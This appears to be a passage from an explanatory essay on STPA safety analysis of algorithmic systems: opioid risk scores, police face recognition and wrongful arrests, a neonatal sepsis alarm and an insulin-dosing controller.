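The team began with 30 losses and merged them into five: death, injury or disability (including untreated pain); unequal treatment of social groups; social and economic injury; worse healthcare; and patients being driven to crime or unsafe treatment. They then listed 11 hazards, including "abandonment", in which a doctor or pharmacist stops serving a patient, and the patient giving up on the medical system. They also listed "excessive false positives", although the *STPA Handbook* would treat a model's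 error rate as a cause of a hazard.

In the control structure, the doctor and the pharmacist control the patient's treatment by writing, filling or refusing prescriptions. The scoring system influences both through its score. State governments are above the doctor and the pharmacist, because most states require them to check the database and can take away their licences if they don't. Police and federal agents are also above them, and use the same data to look for doctors who prescribe too much. The developers are above the scoring system and decide what data it is trained on and what it predicts.

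Pharmacies report the prescriptions they fill, and those reports go into the next score. But NarxCare doesn't measure patient outcomes, as the health law scholar Jennifer Oliva points out in *Dosing Discrimination*. If a pharmacist refuses a prescription and the patient buys a more dangerous drug on the street, the database shows only that the patient is getting fewer opioids.

Jatho and colleagues identified seven main control loops and analysed two of them, patient care and the developers' data decisions. They found 13 UCAs, four about the score itself and nine about the developers' choices. None of the UCAs has a state or a police agency as the controller, although much of the pressure on doctors starts with them.

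### Three patients

The four UCAs about the score are that the system doesn't provide one, provides one, provides one that is too low, or provides one that is too high. The table links each to hazards but mostly omits the context, and it has no loss scenarios. Two patients' cases described in WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) help fill in some of what is missing.

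One patient, a graduate student in Michigan, took opioids for endometriosis, a very painful condition. On her fourth day in hospital, a staff member told her that her scores were high and that she would get no more opioids. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually found a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives for her two sick dogs under her name.

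The unsafe control action (UCA) is that the scoring system provides too high a score when the patient's record includes drugs for someone else. In the loss scenario, the system's process model is wrong because it attributes the dogs' prescriptions to their owner, and the doctor acts on the score without asking about those prescriptions. The patient can't easily correct the record, since Appriss leaves complaints to the states and some states don't allow corrections. The company told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score.

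A test of the model would count this patient as one false positive. It wouldn't show that the dogs were involved unless someone investigated the error, and it wouldn't measure the harm to her.

The other patient, Ryan Ward of Florida, had taken buprenorphine for nearly a decade. Buprenorphine is an opioid that treats addiction and greatly reduces the risk of a fatal overdose. When his usual pharmacy stopped stocking it, six others turned him away. A pharmacist at a seventh saw his very high overdose score, realised that refusing him would increase the danger, and filled the prescription.

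Ward's score may have been right, because someone with a history of addiction can have a high risk of overdose. The UCA is that the system provides a high score when the prescription is for a drug that prevents overdoses. A more accurate model could give Ward the same score, and pharmacists could still refuse him. This is the case's clearest example of a harm that testing the model alone would miss. Appriss says that buprenorphine prescriptions have increased in areas that use NarxCare.

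The table does give a context for the UCA in which the system provides no score: the score defaults to zero and the patient is prone to addiction. For example, a doctor treating a young man with no prescription history after an operation might see a zero, take it to mean low risk and prescribe a month of oxycodone. *Explain Overdose Risk Score*, a guide on the Nevada program's website, advises clinicians who see a low score to consider other sources of risk. This is a sensible safeguard, but the UCA stays on the list because a busy doctor may not read the guide.

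### Scoring the doctors

The database also affects doctors' careers, because prosecutors can target doctors who prescribe more than their peers or to patients with high scores. Jatho and colleagues argue that a doctor's prescribing record across all patients therefore influences decisions about each patient, and that a doctor may refuse a patient the best treatment to protect that record.

Suppose a doctor treats 200 people with opioids, and 20 of them have high scores. That is 10% of the practice. If the doctor drops 15 of those 20, the share falls to 5 out of 185, or less than 3%. On paper the practice looks much safer, but no patient's health has improved, and 15 people have to find their medicine elsewhere. (These numbers are invented.)

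Jatho and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For STPA, this means a control can stop working without anyone changing it. At first, a high share of risky patients might help the police find careless doctors. Once most doctors have learned to drop such patients, a high share also picks out the doctors who kept treating the very sick.

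WIRED cites two findings that fit the loss scenario in which a refused patient turns to a more dangerous supply. In one, about 43% of US clinics refused new patients who needed opioids. In the other, long-term patients whose prescriptions stopped without a good alternative had nearly three times the risk of dying from an overdose. The second finding is only an association, and doctors may have been more likely to cut off patients who were already in trouble.

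STPA can identify such a feedback loop but can't measure how quickly it drifts. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a related loop, in which patients with higher scores visit the hospital more often and those visits change the records used to calculate their later scores. The simulation tracks the model's accuracy over time and whether the gap in scores between two groups grows. Its results depend on assumptions about how patients and doctors respond, so studies of real clinics are still needed.

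### What the score predicts

Jatho and colleagues' main finding is that the risk score has a bad proxy objective. A proxy objective is something developers train a model to predict or improve because the real goal is harder to measure. The stated goal is to reduce addiction and prevent overdoses, but they say the score's target is to reduce drug diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs. If patients who lose their prescriptions switch to street fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, diversion can fall while deaths rise.

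The history of the programs makes this plausible. Sivaraman et al. (2025), in *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, note that many states originally designed them to help police investigate drug crimes. NarxCare itself fits the claim less well. According to a passage quoted by Drug War Facts, some of its scores are meant to represent the risk of non-medical use, which is close to diversion, but a combined score represents the risk of dying from an overdose, which is close to the stated goal.

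Bamboo Health says the combined score highlights similarities to patients who died of unintentional overdoses. Jatho and colleagues themselves mention that state manuals describe key variables as predictors of such deaths. So Jatho and colleagues are probably wrong about the combined score's target, or at least haven't shown that they are right. Confusingly, Bamboo Health also says this score, which it calls the Overdose Risk Score, doesn't predict whether anyone will overdose.

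A doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs to know how the prescription would change the patient's risk. Even if the score were trained on overdose deaths, it would at best estimate how high the risk already is. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk of an overdose with the prescription and 15% without it, while another has a 2% risk with it and 1% without it. A perfectly accurate score would rank the first patient as higher risk. If the doctor therefore refuses that patient and prescribes to the other, both face a higher risk than they would under the opposite decisions.

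Angela Kilby, an economist who built a similar model, told WIRED she found that being flagged as high risk had no correlation with how much a different prescribing decision would lower a patient's chance of developing an addiction. A standard accuracy test can't detect this because it compares the score only with what happened after the actual decision.

### The errors per million patients

Jatho and colleagues take their error rates from Kilby. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, meaning that they had an opioid addiction. That top 1% contained 37% of all the patients who needed help. WIRED reports the 11% but not the 37%. It adds that when the model flagged the top 5% of patients, fewer than 5% of those flagged were true positives.

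For a million patients, this works out as follows:

| | Top 1% flagged | Top 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 1,100 | fewer than 2,500 |
| Flagged wrongly | 8,900 | more than 47,500 |
| Cases missed | about 1,870 | more than 470 |

The estimate of missed cases assumes that the 37% is the top group's share of all cases. If 1,100 patients are 37% of all cases, there are about 2,970 cases per million people, or 0.30%. WIRED reports that Kilby's data covered about 7 million people and about 23,000 cases, or 0.33%. The two rates are close, so the assumption is probably right. This is only a rough check, because Kilby excluded 56% of the cases from training and the model may have scored fewer than 7 million people.

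Overall accuracy would hide most of this. Flagging the top 1% produces about 10,770 errors per million, so the model is right 98.9% of the time. A model that never flagged anyone would help nobody, but it would be right 99.7% of the time.

Still, a patient in the top 1% is 37 times as likely as the average patient to be a true case. Whether 8,900 false alarms are too many depends on how doctors respond to them. Nevada's guide suggests that doctors consider prescribing naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, to patients with scores of 450 or more. Offering naloxone to 8,900 people who don't need it would cost some money and might embarrass some of them, whereas cutting off their painkillers could leave thousands in severe pain. STPA is useful here because it requires the analyst to consider how doctors act on a score as well as the model's errors.

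These error rates are also for Kilby's model, not NarxCare. Jatho and colleagues say she used the same kinds of data and features as the commercial scores. But according to WIRED, she couldn't get access to the prescription databases and used insurance claims from 2005 to 2012 instead, while Appriss says its scores use only the databases. Her model also predicted diagnosed addiction, not overdose. Lynn Webster, who designed an earlier screening questionnaire, told Pain News Network that patients without an addiction can overdose too, some of them even when they take their medicine exactly as prescribed.

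Studies of scores in use have had mixed results. In *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) independently compared one NarxCare score with a World Health Organization screening test. Bamboo Health's *Peer Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution* quotes a favourable conclusion that NarxCare works as an initial screener. Sivaraman et al. found that a model for Pennsylvania's program tracked fatal overdoses well, although fewer than 50 in 10,000 patients died. But the first outside evaluation of a rival score, from the health-records company Epic, had discouraging results, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

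### What the team already knew

Jatho and colleagues say STPA revealed the goal mismatch in the first steps of the analysis, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to identify it. This is their strongest claim for the method, but the evidence for it is weak.

The workshop paper acknowledges that others had already found the mismatch. It cites Kilby's work, and its analysis used research on these scores as an input. WIRED had described Oliva's criticisms and Kilby's results in 2021, a year before the paper was published. Someone who had read that article could raise the problem in the first hour of a meeting without STPA.

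Their tables don't show it coming up immediately either. None of the 11 hazards mentions diversion or the model's objective. The closest entry is a UCA from the third step, for the control action "define objective function". The table links this UCA to every hazard except a leaked score but doesn't specify what is wrong with the objective, so the entry would fit almost any medical model with a badly chosen target.

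The comparison of effort is also unfair because the earlier researchers did a different job. An analyst can ask in a minute whether less diversion saves lives, but Kilby analysed insurance claims from 38 states to find out how restrictions affected patients.

The paper also suggests that STPA could have revealed a similar mismatch in a health-benefits score, but Obermeyer and colleagues had already exposed that mismatch in 2019. A better test would give an unfamiliar system to several teams, some using STPA and others a different method, and compare what they found. Even so, the entry for the objective function has some value because it makes a developer write down what the model is supposed to achieve and compare that with what it is trained on. This takes very little effort before launch.

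### Did the scores cause deaths?

Jatho and colleagues also cite national statistics showing that as states adopted monitoring programs, diversion and opioid prescribing fell but overdose deaths rose. WIRED reports that prescribing fell 60% between 2011 and 2020, while the death rate at least doubled. Jatho and colleagues cautiously conclude that the programs could be having the opposite of their intended effect.

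These trends can't establish that. Oliva attributes the record number of deaths in 2020 mainly to illicit drugs such as fentanyl. Some of the people who died may have turned to those drugs after a doctor stopped prescribing them opioids, but fentanyl might have killed just as many people even if no state had used a risk score.

Kilby's thesis, *The economics of pain management* (2016), has better evidence because it compares states that introduced monitoring laws at different times. Kilby found that the restrictions reduced opioid overdose deaths by about 12%. Jatho and colleagues cite the thesis but don't mention this result, which goes against their suggestion.

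The thesis supports other parts of their analysis. Hospital patients had more pain, and injured workers missed more days of work. Kilby estimated the costs at $12.1 billion a year and the benefits from lives saved at $7.3 billion. She also found that heroin use rose in the short run when illicit prescription opioids became scarcer, which fits the scenario of people moving to a more dangerous supply, but that less medical prescribing reduced demand for heroin in the long run.

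Kilby studied the monitoring laws, and the states in her data introduced their databases between 2004 and 2014. Appriss only acquired the algorithm it developed into NarxCare in 2014, so her results can't show whether the scores themselves prevent or cause deaths. Appriss reported that NarxCare sped up the decline in prescribing by about 10% in six states. When asked about the effects on patients, its data science manager said the company was still looking for outcome data. Researchers could compare states by when they introduced the scores, as Kilby did with the laws, and measure deaths and untreated pain as well as prescriptions.

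## Police face recognition: analysing the development team's decisions

Police use face recognition to identify strangers, such as a shoplifter on a security video. An officer uploads a picture of the face, called the probe image, and the software returns the most similar-looking people from a database of known people. After analysing the opioid scores, Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a generic system of this kind. They had no access to a version that police use, so they relied on patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and government testimony. They also studied public documentation for programmers and requested limited access for testing.

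Such searches were already common. The FBI received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, or almost 9,000 a month. But the US had no standard guidance on how police should use the results. Some agencies had a trained team to check them, while in others a lone investigator with little or no training ran the search.

### Losses to individuals and to society

The team divided its nine losses into individual and societal groups because these concerned different parts of the system and short lists were easier to work with. The five individual losses are physical harm or harassment, missed opportunities such as a job, wasted time and money, lost confidence in the justice system, and lost privacy. The four societal losses are injustice (wrongful convictions, or no conviction at all), wasted public resources, lost opportunities for a whole demographic group, and a surveillance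 state.

One arrest can cause both kinds of loss. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a false match, and he spent ten days in jail, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which concerns a later arrest. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found no indication that anyone charged that person. The public may therefore have lost a conviction as well as the $300,000 Woodbridge paid to settle Parks's lawsuit.

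The 21 hazards include a wrongful warrant, a false match, a perpetrator who isn't in the database, and software that works less well for some demographic groups. Four hazards lead to all nine losses: investigators' cognitive bias, operator error, unauthorised use, and tampering with the photos in the database.

### The developers as controllers

Jatho and colleagues drew two control structures that are connected at the face-recognition algorithm. One covers operation, when investigators use the results. In the other, the development team is the controller, its decisions are the control actions, and the controlled processes are three phases of the product's life. The table gives one example from each phase.

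| Phase | Decision | UCA | Some of the linked hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing and data | Which photos to accept | The team sets no criteria | Mislabelled photos, tampering, false matches |
| Modelling | How many candidates a search returns | The team sets the number too high | False matches |
| Deployment, observation and audit | Which results trigger corrective action | The team sets no limits | Wrongful warrants, overconfident investigators |

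As in DeepSTPA, the analyst checks each of these decisions against the UCA types. For example, if the developers start being selective about photos only after training, the model may already have learned from images the company had no right to use.

One of the modelling entries is at least misleading. It lists missed matches as the result of a low threshold and false matches as the result of a high one. This is true of the number of candidates, which the entry also covers, but the reverse is true of a similarity threshold, because a low one lets more lookalikes through. A developer who applied the entry to a similarity score would adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

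All 32 UCAs come from the development side, which leaves five hazards without any UCA: investigators' bias, operator error, missing guidance on use, altered probe images and leaked identities. The first two are among the four hazards that lead to every loss. Qi and colleagues found the opposite gap in most of the studies they surveyed.

### When nobody defines success

One control action in the first phase is to define social and ethical success metrics, which measure whether the system's results are good for the people it affects. The unsafe control action (UCA) is that the team doesn't provide metrics that account for social and ethical impacts. Jatho and colleagues link this UCA to eight hazards: wrongful warrants, overconfident investigators, evasion of the software, unauthorised use, false matches, missed matches, unequal performance between demographic groups, and faces the software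 fails to locate properly.

Suppose the developers measure only how often the software finds the right person in a set of test photos. They choose the settings that maximise this number, and nobody counts the innocent people who appear in the results. An investigator then sees a high score with no warning about its weaknesses, trusts it too much and requests a warrant. Jatho and colleagues list injustice, missed opportunities and lost confidence in the justice system among the losses from this chain of events.

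They don't print any safety constraints. Inverting the UCA gives a general one: the team must define social and ethical success metrics before it builds the system. Nobody could test a product against that, so the developers would need more specific constraints, such as these:

| Hazard | Possible safety constraint |
|---|---|
| False match | The team must measure how often a search returns only innocent people, using probe images as poor as those police have |
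| Unequal performance | The team must measure false matches for each demographic group at the settings police use |
| Overconfident investigator | The results must show how often candidates with similar scores were the wrong person |
| Wrongful warrant | The team must find out what happened after each search that led to an arrest |

A test of the model can check the first two constraints, but the UCA is about the decision to run that test. The last constraint requires feedback that mostly doesn't exist. The Washington Post reports that few police departments keep records of their searches. According to the AI Incident Database, 2,500 searches in Miami led to at least 186 arrests, but fewer than 7% of defendants learned that police had used the technology. A defendant who doesn't know about a match can't dispute it, so the developers are unlikely to hear if it was wrong.

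### What "99%+" leaves out

Jatho and colleagues mention a vendor that advertises "99%+ accuracy across all demographics". They don't name it in the main text, but their references point to Clearview AI, which has a database of over 30 billion photos from the internet. They cite a report by the US standards agency NIST for the claim. That report covers verification, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. A police search is harder because the software has to compare one photo with millions, and the right person may not be among them.

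The Washington Post reports that face-recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But no one has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list. Clearview's search results carry a disclaimer that the technology can't provide a reliable identification, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

"Across all demographics" can also hide large differences. If the software is right 99.9% of the time for one group and 99.1% for another, both figures are above 99%, but the second group's error rate is nine times as high. In federal tests in 2019, some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the gaps are now very small for the top-ranked algorithms,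 so this objection is weaker against the best current software.

To show that even 99.9% might not be enough, Jatho and colleagues imagine using the system on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City. An error rate of 0.1% gives

5,400,000 × 0.001 = 5,400 misidentified people.

This assumes that the system checks every adult once, which resembles live scanning, where cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a trial and reported eight incorrect alerts, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. If 0.1% of scans had produced an incorrect alert, there would have been about 905. But the system raised only 209 alerts in total, so nearly 4% of its alerts were wrong.

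Police looking for an unknown suspect don't check every adult. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each search, the FBI's 9,000 monthly requests would produce about nine errors a month. If it applied to each comparison between two photos, a single search of 5.4 million photos would produce about 5,400 false matches. Even at an invented rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search of FACES, a Florida police database that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, would produce about 38. When the perpetrator isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however accurate the software is. Jatho and colleagues list this as a hazard but leave it out of their calculation.

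### From a lookalike to a warrant

In the wrongful-arrest scenario, the software returns a photo of someone who only looks like the perpetrator. A witness, presumably unaware of how police found the photo, wrongly confirms the match. Police treat this as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and get a warrant.

The arrest of Robert Dillon, from Fort Myers, Florida, followed almost the same steps, if the allegations in the ACLU of Florida's complaint are correct. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The responding officer photographed the security footage with a phone, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), so the probe image was grainy and the face was partly in shadow. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's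 wrongful* (2026) reports that the search returned Dillon as a 93% match and that a restaurant employee picked his photo from a line-up. The employee hadn't seen the crime. The investigator had checked licence-plate readers, which had no record of Dillon's vehicles in the area, but left this out of the warrant application. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months after the arrest.

The 93% measures how similar the two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A former security officer at a Reno casino described up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

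A witness who picks the suspect from a line-up adds little evidence to a face recognition match. Police build a line-up by surrounding the suspect's photo with photos of similar-looking people. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explains that the software has already chosen the suspect for looking like the perpetrator, so the other photos will resemble the perpetrator less. A witness who remembers the face perfectly could still pick an innocent suspect, and police would then count the match and the identification as two pieces of evidence, although both result from the same error.

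Jatho and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that the analysis produces this scenario "mechanically". No hazard or UCA mentions a witness, and when they trace the scenario in an appendix, they leave the witness out. An analysis of the operational side could have produced a UCA such as "the investigator requests a warrant when the only evidence is a face match and a witness who picked the matched photo", but they didn't publish one.

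The scenario wasn't new either when Jatho and colleagues published their analysis in February 2023. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and a line-up in which a security guard who hadn't witnessed the theft picked his photo. National media reported the arrest that June.

| Link | In the analysis? | Public before February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| The software returns a lookalike | Yes, as a hazard with UCAs | Yes |
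| The investigator trusts the match too much | Yes, as a hazard with UCAs | Yes |
| A witness confirms the lookalike | Only in the scenario | Yes |
| Police get a warrant | Yes, as a hazard with UCAs | Yes |
| The warrant application hides the search or its weaknesses | No | Yes, as an allegation in Williams's lawsuit |
| The match is correct, but the person is innocent | No | No, in the cases described below |

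The analysis organised known problems and connected some of them to developers' decisions. The pattern it described continued. The same month, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and line-up. By June 2026, the ACLU of Florida had counted 15 known wrongful arrests after incorrect matches, more than half of them involving a line-up.

In other cases, an officer confirmed the match without any witness. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, compared a mugshot with bank footage and concluded that they showed the same man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime. In the sworn complaint, the detective mentioned only "investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. In STPA terms, the judge who approves a warrant is also a controller, and a complaint like this one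 gives the judge a false process model.

### Correct matches and innocent people

Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 on suspicion of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check. The face recognition software had correctly identified him in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 check the same day.

In Jacksonville, someone took a father's photos from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Police used face recognition to find the man in the photos and arrested him, though he had nothing to do with the messages (The Florida Trib, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, 2026).

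Both searches would count as successes in an accuracy test, and perfect software would have led police to the same two men. They are therefore better examples than Dillon's of harm that testing the model can't reveal. The published analysis missed this route to harm because its UCAs cover only the developers' actions. The closest hazards it lists involve people who trick the software or database photos with the wrong name.

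Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), police had run a face recognition search on the photo from a fake ID that the thief used, but wrongly believed that the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. The police chief later pointed out that the person pictured on a fake ID isn't necessarily the one who used it. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the software came from Clearview.

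A single UCA would cover all three arrests, in which the investigator requests a warrant when only a photo connects the person to the crime. The matching safety constraint is that police must find independent evidence before requesting a warrant.

Many departments already have a written rule like this. Jacksonville Beach adopted one in 2022, before Dillon's arrest, but didn't specify what evidence officers needed or who had to review the application. The Washington Post examined 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match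 Proceed* (2026).

Detroit went further in its 2024 settlement with Williams. Its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up, and Indiana has put a similar rule into law, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. Their April 2026 list of known wrongful arrests has three from Detroit, all before the settlement. That is weak evidence that the rule works, because many cases take years to become public. Detroit police also run 91% fewer searches than in 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

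## A sepsis alarm and an insulin pump: medical systems with and without a human decision

An opioid score or a face match does harm only when someone acts on it. The same is true of some medical software, but other medical software acts on the patient directly. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to one system of each type. The first is an early-warning system under development in the Netherlands. It uses a regression model to estimate a preterm infant's risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that begins days or weeks after birth. A clinician decides how to respond to the warning. The second is a Canadian controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without human approval.

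The lead author did both analyses. For the sepsis alarm, she had one preliminary meeting with the machine-learning developer and data scientist, and otherwise relied mainly on a peer-reviewed article about the project. For the insulin controller, she met monthly with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin injection. This is better access than Jatho and colleagues had to the opioid scores. She also checked the results with subject-matter experts, but the paper doesn't mention interviews with neonatal nurses or people with diabetes.

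Rismani and colleagues list four losses for each system and sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of loss | Sepsis alarm | Insulin controller |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death or injury of a preterm infant | Death or injury of the patient |
| Performance-related | Lost time; damage to the physician's reputation | Lost efficiency; lost money |
| Sociotechnical | Loss of patient privacy | Lower quality of life (comfort and autonomy) |

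They then drew three system boundaries for each case, with a control diagram for each boundary. For the sepsis alarm, the boundaries cover data collection and processing, model development, and use of the alarm in hospital. For the insulin controller, they cover model development, model operation, and the patient's use of the device, including the choice not to use it. That choice gives the patient some control, but not over individual doses.

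### When advice becomes a command

In the hospital, the alarm system warns the physician, who decides whether to order a blood test and learns more about the infant's condition from the result. The alarm's place in the control diagram depends on the hospital's rules. The alarm is feedback if the physician may ignore it, and the physician is then at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires physicians to act on it, the alarm is a control action, and the alarm system moves above the physician. The same software, with the same accuracy on a test set, can be used in either case.

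When the alarm is feedback, the unsafe control actions (UCAs) belong to the physician, who might order a blood test too late. A wrong alarm is one possible cause. When the alarm is a command, the alarm system can have UCAs of its own. The hospital also becomes a controller, because its rule can be unsafe if, for example, it requires a blood test after every alarm, even for a tiny infant who has already lost a lot of blood to testing.

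Real hospitals may fall somewhere in between. A physician who is free to ignore an alarm may still follow it because ignoring it would be hard to defend if the infant died. Rismani and colleagues list a wrong alarm as an unsafe control action (UCA) even though the clinician makes the final decision.

### Input variables that already contain the suspicion

One UCA occurs long before the alarm reaches a hospital, when the data-processing team selects input variables that contain information about clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The system is supposed to warn before anyone suspects sepsis, and a model that relies on these variables can't give that early warning.

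Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they didn't use for training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data. It doesn't reveal this UCA, because the held-out records contain the same variables as the training records.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 infants, of whom 100 developed sepsis. Doctors had ordered a blood culture for 90 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900, and the order is one of the input variables. A model that simply raised an alarm whenever it found an order would catch 90% of the cases and give false alarms for only 5% of the other infants. In use, the alarm should come before a doctor has any reason to order a culture. At that point the same model would catch no cases at all. (These numbers are invented.)

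A larger test set wouldn't help, and records from another hospital might not either if its doctors also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. The developers could cut off each infant's record before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis and test the model on what remains. They could also run the system silently in a hospital and compare when its alarms occur with when doctors become concerned. These tests can expose the problem, but someone first has to recognise that the ordinary test is inadequate.

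Finding all the variables that reveal clinicians' suspicion also takes clinical knowledge. A blood culture order is an obvious example, but the number of temperature readings can reveal it too, because nurses may take more when an infant seems unwell. In the cases Rismani and colleagues analysed, a common loss scenario is a missing feedback loop between teams, as when developers use data that another group collected earlier. A data team that never talks to the nurses could easily keep the temperature count without realising what it reveals.

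Rismani and colleagues don't claim that the Dutch developers made this mistake. Machine-learning engineers call the general problem data leakage, and an experienced engineer might have found it without STPA. But STPA treats the choice of variables as a control action, so the analyst has to ask who makes that choice and who can tell them it is wrong.

### A wrong alarm that the physician cannot interpret

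In the other UCA, the system gives a wrong alarm in the hospital. In the loss scenario, the physician doesn't understand why the alarm went off and orders the wrong test or makes the wrong diagnosis. For example, a loose sensor might make a healthy infant's heart rate appear to drop. A physician who sees on the screen that heart rate triggered the alarm can check the sensor, but one who sees only a high risk of sepsis may look for an infection that isn't there.

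A held-out test can count wrong alarms but can't measure how physicians respond to them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists possible causes of unsafe actions by human operators, including missing or unclear information, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. For the sepsis alarm, addressing these causes could require a better screen, more training or a clearer protocol.

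Explanations from the system, the obvious remedy, can also cause problems. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a clinician who works with a diagnostic model and its explanations. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it doesn't fit their understanding.

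They propose comparing several explanation methods and warning the clinician when the methods disagree. They tested the comparison on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, where 1 means the highlighted areas are identical. Two methods based on medical concepts agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

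The low overlap is a problem for the proposed warning. Hagiwara and colleagues count 0.4 or less as low agreement, and with an average of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, nearly every image would fall below that. Their example of a case that needs a second look scored 0.363, almost three times the average. Clinicians will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on nearly every image, though Hagiwara and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with them.

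### Insulin without a clinician in between

The insulin controller reads the patient's glucose level and chooses a dose, the pump delivers it, and a later reading gives feedback. Choosing the dose is difficult because insulin starts working after a delay and then keeps working for a long time. This case is based on *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023), which points out that earlier reinforcement-learning work on glucose control mostly assumed the controller needed only the current reading. Such a controller could give more insulin while earlier doses were still lowering the patient's glucose.

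In STPA terms, its process model is missing the insulin that is still active. Basu and colleagues add this with a running total:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + a(t − 1)

Here E(t) is the insulin effect still active at time *t*, a(t − 1) is the previous dose, and λ is the share of the effect that remains after each step. If λ is 0.8 and the controller gives 2 units at each of three steps, the total rises from 2 to 3.6 and then to 4.88. A controller that used only its last dose would count 2 units, less than half of what is still active.

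Testing the controller alone can reveal this error if the test includes a simulated patient who responds to each dose. Basu and colleagues used a simulator with 30 virtual patients and trained their controller for one of them, chosen at random. A test on held-out sepsis records is different because the model's output can't change what happens to the infant.

But a simulator can miss problems outside the simulated patient. In the UCA that Rismani and colleagues give for this case, the pump can't release the necessary amount of insulin at a given time. FMEA would also find this component failure, but combined with the running total it produces another loss scenario. If the total counts the doses the controller has ordered, a blocked pump makes it too high. The controller may then hold back insulin because its process model includes doses that never reached the patient. A simulator in which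 every dose arrives wouldn't reveal this. One possible safety constraint is that the pump must report how much insulin it has delivered and the controller must use that figure.

The glucose readings can also be wrong, perhaps because someone has tampered with them. STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, adds attackers to the possible causes of a UCA. *SAMD* (2026) describes a tool for finding ways to feed false data into medical devices that use machine learning. In the insulin case, a falsely high reading could lead directly to an overdose, because there is no clinician in the loop who might question it.

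Comparing the losses with the controller's reward function exposes other gaps. During training, the controller loses 100 points and the run ends if glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200. A level of 69 therefore carries the same penalty as a level of 201, although very low glucose is usually the more immediate danger. Smaller penalties apply when the level is below 100 and not rising, or above 150 and rising. Basu and colleagues also penalize insulin doses to avoid building up insulin resistance, in which the body stops responding to small doses. The penalties don't account for the patient's comfort or autonomy, which Rismani and colleagues list as a loss, so a controller could score very well and still make the patient's life miserable.

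### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience and a third case, about image generators, to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA and adds examples and prompts for AI systems. For instance, it recommends using existing lists of algorithmic harms to identify losses, which would help an analyst who might otherwise consider only death and injury.

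The paper sorts the UCAs from the cases into three kinds:

- Functional UCAs come from a controller that malfunctions, such as the insulin pump that can't deliver enough.
- Poor design decisions and misuse include the choice of variables that contain clinicians' suspicions.
- Communication and coordination problems include developers who receive the wrong safety requirements.

These are useful reminders of where to look, but they mostly describe causes, which belong in the loss scenarios under the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst who uses PHASE still needs to write down the action and its context.

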